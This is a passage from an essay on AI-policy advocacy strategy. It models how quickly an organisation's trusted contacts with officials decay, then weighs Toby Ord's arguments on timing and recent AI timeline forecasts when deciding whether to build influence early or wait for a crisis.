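An example with illustrative numbers shows what such losses do to an early start. Suppose an organisation gains 20 trusted contacts a year and loses 30% of its existing stock each year, which is roughly the rate at which Senate offices lose staff. If g is the number it gains each year, d the share it loses and n the number of years it has been working, its stock is

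(g / d) × (1 − (1 − d)ⁿ)

Suppose an organization makes 20 contacts a year and loses 30% of its existing ones each year. It has 20 after one year and 34 after two, because 14 of the first 20 remain and it has added 20 more. It has about 55 after five years and about 65 after ten. It can never have more than about 67, because it would then lose 20 contacts a year, as many as it gains.

| Years of work | Loses 50% a year | Loses 30% a year | Loses 10% a year | Loses 5% a year |
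|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 34 | 38 | 39 |
| 5 | 39 | 55 | 82 | 90 |
| 10 | 40 | 65 | 130 | 161 |
| Ceiling | 40 | 67 | 200 | 400 |

If the organisation loses 30% of its contacts a year, winning the trust of another 100 officials in years six to ten leaves it with only nine more contacts than it had at the end of year five. It can expect to have one of its 20 first-year contacts left by the tenth year. If it loses half its contacts a year, as it might if it dealt only with House staff, it gains almost nothing after year five.

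A change of government makes an early start worth even less. Suppose one comes at the end of year five and removes 80% of the organisation's 55 contacts, leaving 11, and a rival starts from nothing on the same day. A year later, the older organisation has 28 contacts and the rival has 20. After three years, they have 48 and 44, so five extra years of work have left the older organisation only four contacts ahead. It lost most of its advantage as soon as the government changed.

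An institutional reputation may behave more like the right-hand column. It can be measured in the same units, as the number of officials who would act on a report because of the name on the cover. If that number shrinks by only 5% a year, an organisation has 161 such officials after ten years and is still far from its ceiling. After ten years of doing nothing, it would keep about 60% of its reputation, compared with 3% of a stock of personal contacts that shrinks by 30% a year.

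Nobody has measured how fast an organisation's reputation fades, so the 5% is a guess. RAND has kept its reputation since the 1940s, but a scandal could destroy a reputation in a week, and a change of government can hurt an institution that one party associates with the other. A reputation and a set of friendships are also unlikely to grow at the same speed for the same effort.

The example probably undervalues personal ties. It treats every departure as a complete loss, but some officials introduce an adviser to their successors. If half of them do, the yearly loss falls from 30% to 15% and the ceiling doubles to 133 contacts. An organisation could therefore gain a lot by asking a departing official to make one introductory phone call. Contacts can also become more valuable over time, since a junior aide in 2026 may be running a committee's staff by 2036, but the example counts an aide and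 a staff director equally.

An organisation still has a good reason to start early, because nobody knows when the crisis will come. If it knew that the crisis was exactly ten years away, waiting three years to begin would leave it with about four fewer contacts. If the crisis is instead equally likely to come at the end of any of the next ten years, an organisation that begins now will have 52 contacts on average when it comes, and one that begins in three years will have 32. About half of that gap comes from crises in the first three years, when the late starter would have no contacts.

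### Ord's argument about timing

The philosopher Toby Ord considered a more general version of this problem in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (July 2014). He starts from a reason for delay that he calls nearsightedness. The further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what it will look like and what would help, so people who work on it early may work on the wrong thing. Other things being equal, this makes an hour of work on an existential risk worth more the later it comes.

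He gives reasons why other things may not be equal. Early work can change the direction of later work, and this matters more the sooner it happens. It can improve the people doing it, as a degree does. It can attract more people or money, and he suggests that an hour spent building a movement could produce a hundred hours of labour later. Finally, some projects have stages that must be done in order, so extra workers at the end can't make up for a late start. He is least certain of this reason because the business examples he knows of cover a couple of years at most.

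Ord puts political influence among the things worth gaining early. An adviser can apply it to whatever turns out to matter, so its value depends less on foreseeing the problem than the value of specialised research does. Ord guesses that specialised research done early might have less than a tenth of the value it would have later, while work on growth or direction might be ten times as valuable early as it would be later.

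But Ord counts gaining influence as self-improvement only if it produces a lasting gain and requires "only a small upkeep". Personal contacts that disappear at 30% a year clearly fail this test, because by the time the organisation in the example approaches its ceiling, nearly all its work goes into replacing people who have left. An institutional reputation that fades at 5% a year might pass, and so might a trained specialist who understands how a ministry works. Ord's argument therefore supports founding a respected institute in 2014 much more strongly than it supports getting to know a minister's adviser that year.

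The argument about stages also applies to trust. An official who judges an adviser by past reports has to see one report turn out right before it can affect how she reads the next. She will trust an adviser who has given her ten good reports more than any of ten advisers who have each given her one. This is a reason to start building trust some time before a crisis, but a couple of years may be enough if the official consults the adviser often.

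Ord was also planning for a distant event. He cited a survey of 174 experts whose median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading AI researchers. He therefore thought most of the risk was 25 to 35 years away. Almost any personal tie to an official would have lapsed several times in that time.

### If powerful AI is close

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, greatly shortened its forecasts in its November 2026 *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All its authors now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 between 35% and 65%.

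On these forecasts, how long these assets last hardly matters. An organisation that begins in January 2027 will have 20 contacts by the end of that year whether it later loses 5% of them a year or 50%. After two years, losing 30% a year instead of 5% leaves it with only five fewer contacts. How quickly an adviser can gain trust and what ties she already has matter much more. Newcomers would do better to join an organisation that officials already know than to spend years building the reputation of a new one. Advisers who have been saving their credibility for a later crisis would have less reason to keep saving it.

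Short forecasts also make it much clearer whom to approach. Trump's term runs until January 2029, and the Congress that takes office in January 2027 sits until the same month. If the decisive events come before then, most of the elected officials who will face them in Washington are already known. The weeks when new committee chairs are hiring staff and choosing subjects would then be an unusually good time to approach them, and an adviser can plan for those weeks because the date is fixed.

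Planning only for this case would be rash. Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that experts disagree too much for anyone to rely on one date. His median estimate for the arrival of AI that transforms the world is 2038, with an 80% range from three to a hundred years away. He recommends that governments and civil society do more to prepare for an early arrival, but he suspects that people who already work on AI risk may have gone from preparing for it to betting on it.

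That essay draws on an older forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, who gave a 27% chance that AI as good as top experts would arrive by 2028. The AI Futures Project's new range is well above that, which strengthens the case for preparing quickly. Kokotajlo's older forecast also gave a 28% chance that such AI would arrive in the current presidential term, 35% in the next and 37% later. Anyone who believed those figures would have expected at least one new president, and probably new officials, before it arrived.

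If Ord's median is right, three presidential elections will come first. At a loss of 30% a year, an organisation would have fewer than 2% of today's contacts left in 2038. Ord recommends different work for such a long wait, including founding research fields, training students and rising to a senior position in a large organisation or government. When he first met Allan Dafoe about ten years earlier, he didn't know what Dafoe meant by "AI governance". The field now has hundreds of specialists, and governments want to hire them. Ord picked this single success himself, but it is a good example of early work that didn't depend on any particular official staying in post.

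He also warns against adapting too closely to the people now in power. Advisers planning for a long period should be less willing to compromise their values to please today's governments and companies, or to say things that will discredit them if powerful AI is slow to arrive. An adviser who tells a minister in 2026 that everything will change by 2028 may get his full attention, but if she is wrong, she is likely to have less credibility with his successor.

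### The case for waiting

Waiting has drawbacks, but people who urge early preparation usually underrate its advantages. One is that it reduces the risk of cultivating the wrong office. According to Dunn, the bodies competing for influence over AI in Whitehall after ChatGPT's release included DSIT, the Office for AI, the AI Council, the Government Digital Service and the Central Digital and Data Office. None had clear authority over the others. An adviser who chose the AI Council in 2022 chose badly, and it is hard to see how she could have known. By late 2026 it was much clearer that the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet mattered, and an adviser who had waited could go straight there.

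Early ties to one government can also count against an adviser with the next. People who helped with Biden's 2023 order had to deal in 2025 with a president who had promised to revoke it, while newcomers had no such history to explain.

Officials are also much easier to meet once they are interested. Akash Wasil had 50 to 70 meetings in two months of 2023, and thought he could not have had that many on another subject. Suppose public alarm triples the number of contacts an organisation can make, from 20 a year to 60. In one year of alarm it would make almost as many contacts as the 65 it would still have after ten quiet years, and all of them would be officials in post at the time. The organisation could spend the quiet years on research, or on this year's bill, and start making contacts when officials began asking questions.

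Whether an organisation can wait for a crisis before building relationships depends on how long the policy window stays open. Congress took fifteen months to pass the reporting law after the SolarWinds hack, and the Bletchley summit took place about five months after Sunak announced it. A capable newcomer could have met many of the relevant officials in that time. But the bank rescue passed within three weeks of Lehman's failure, and the White House accord apparently took about a week. An organisation that had waited for either of those to start meeting officials would have been too late.
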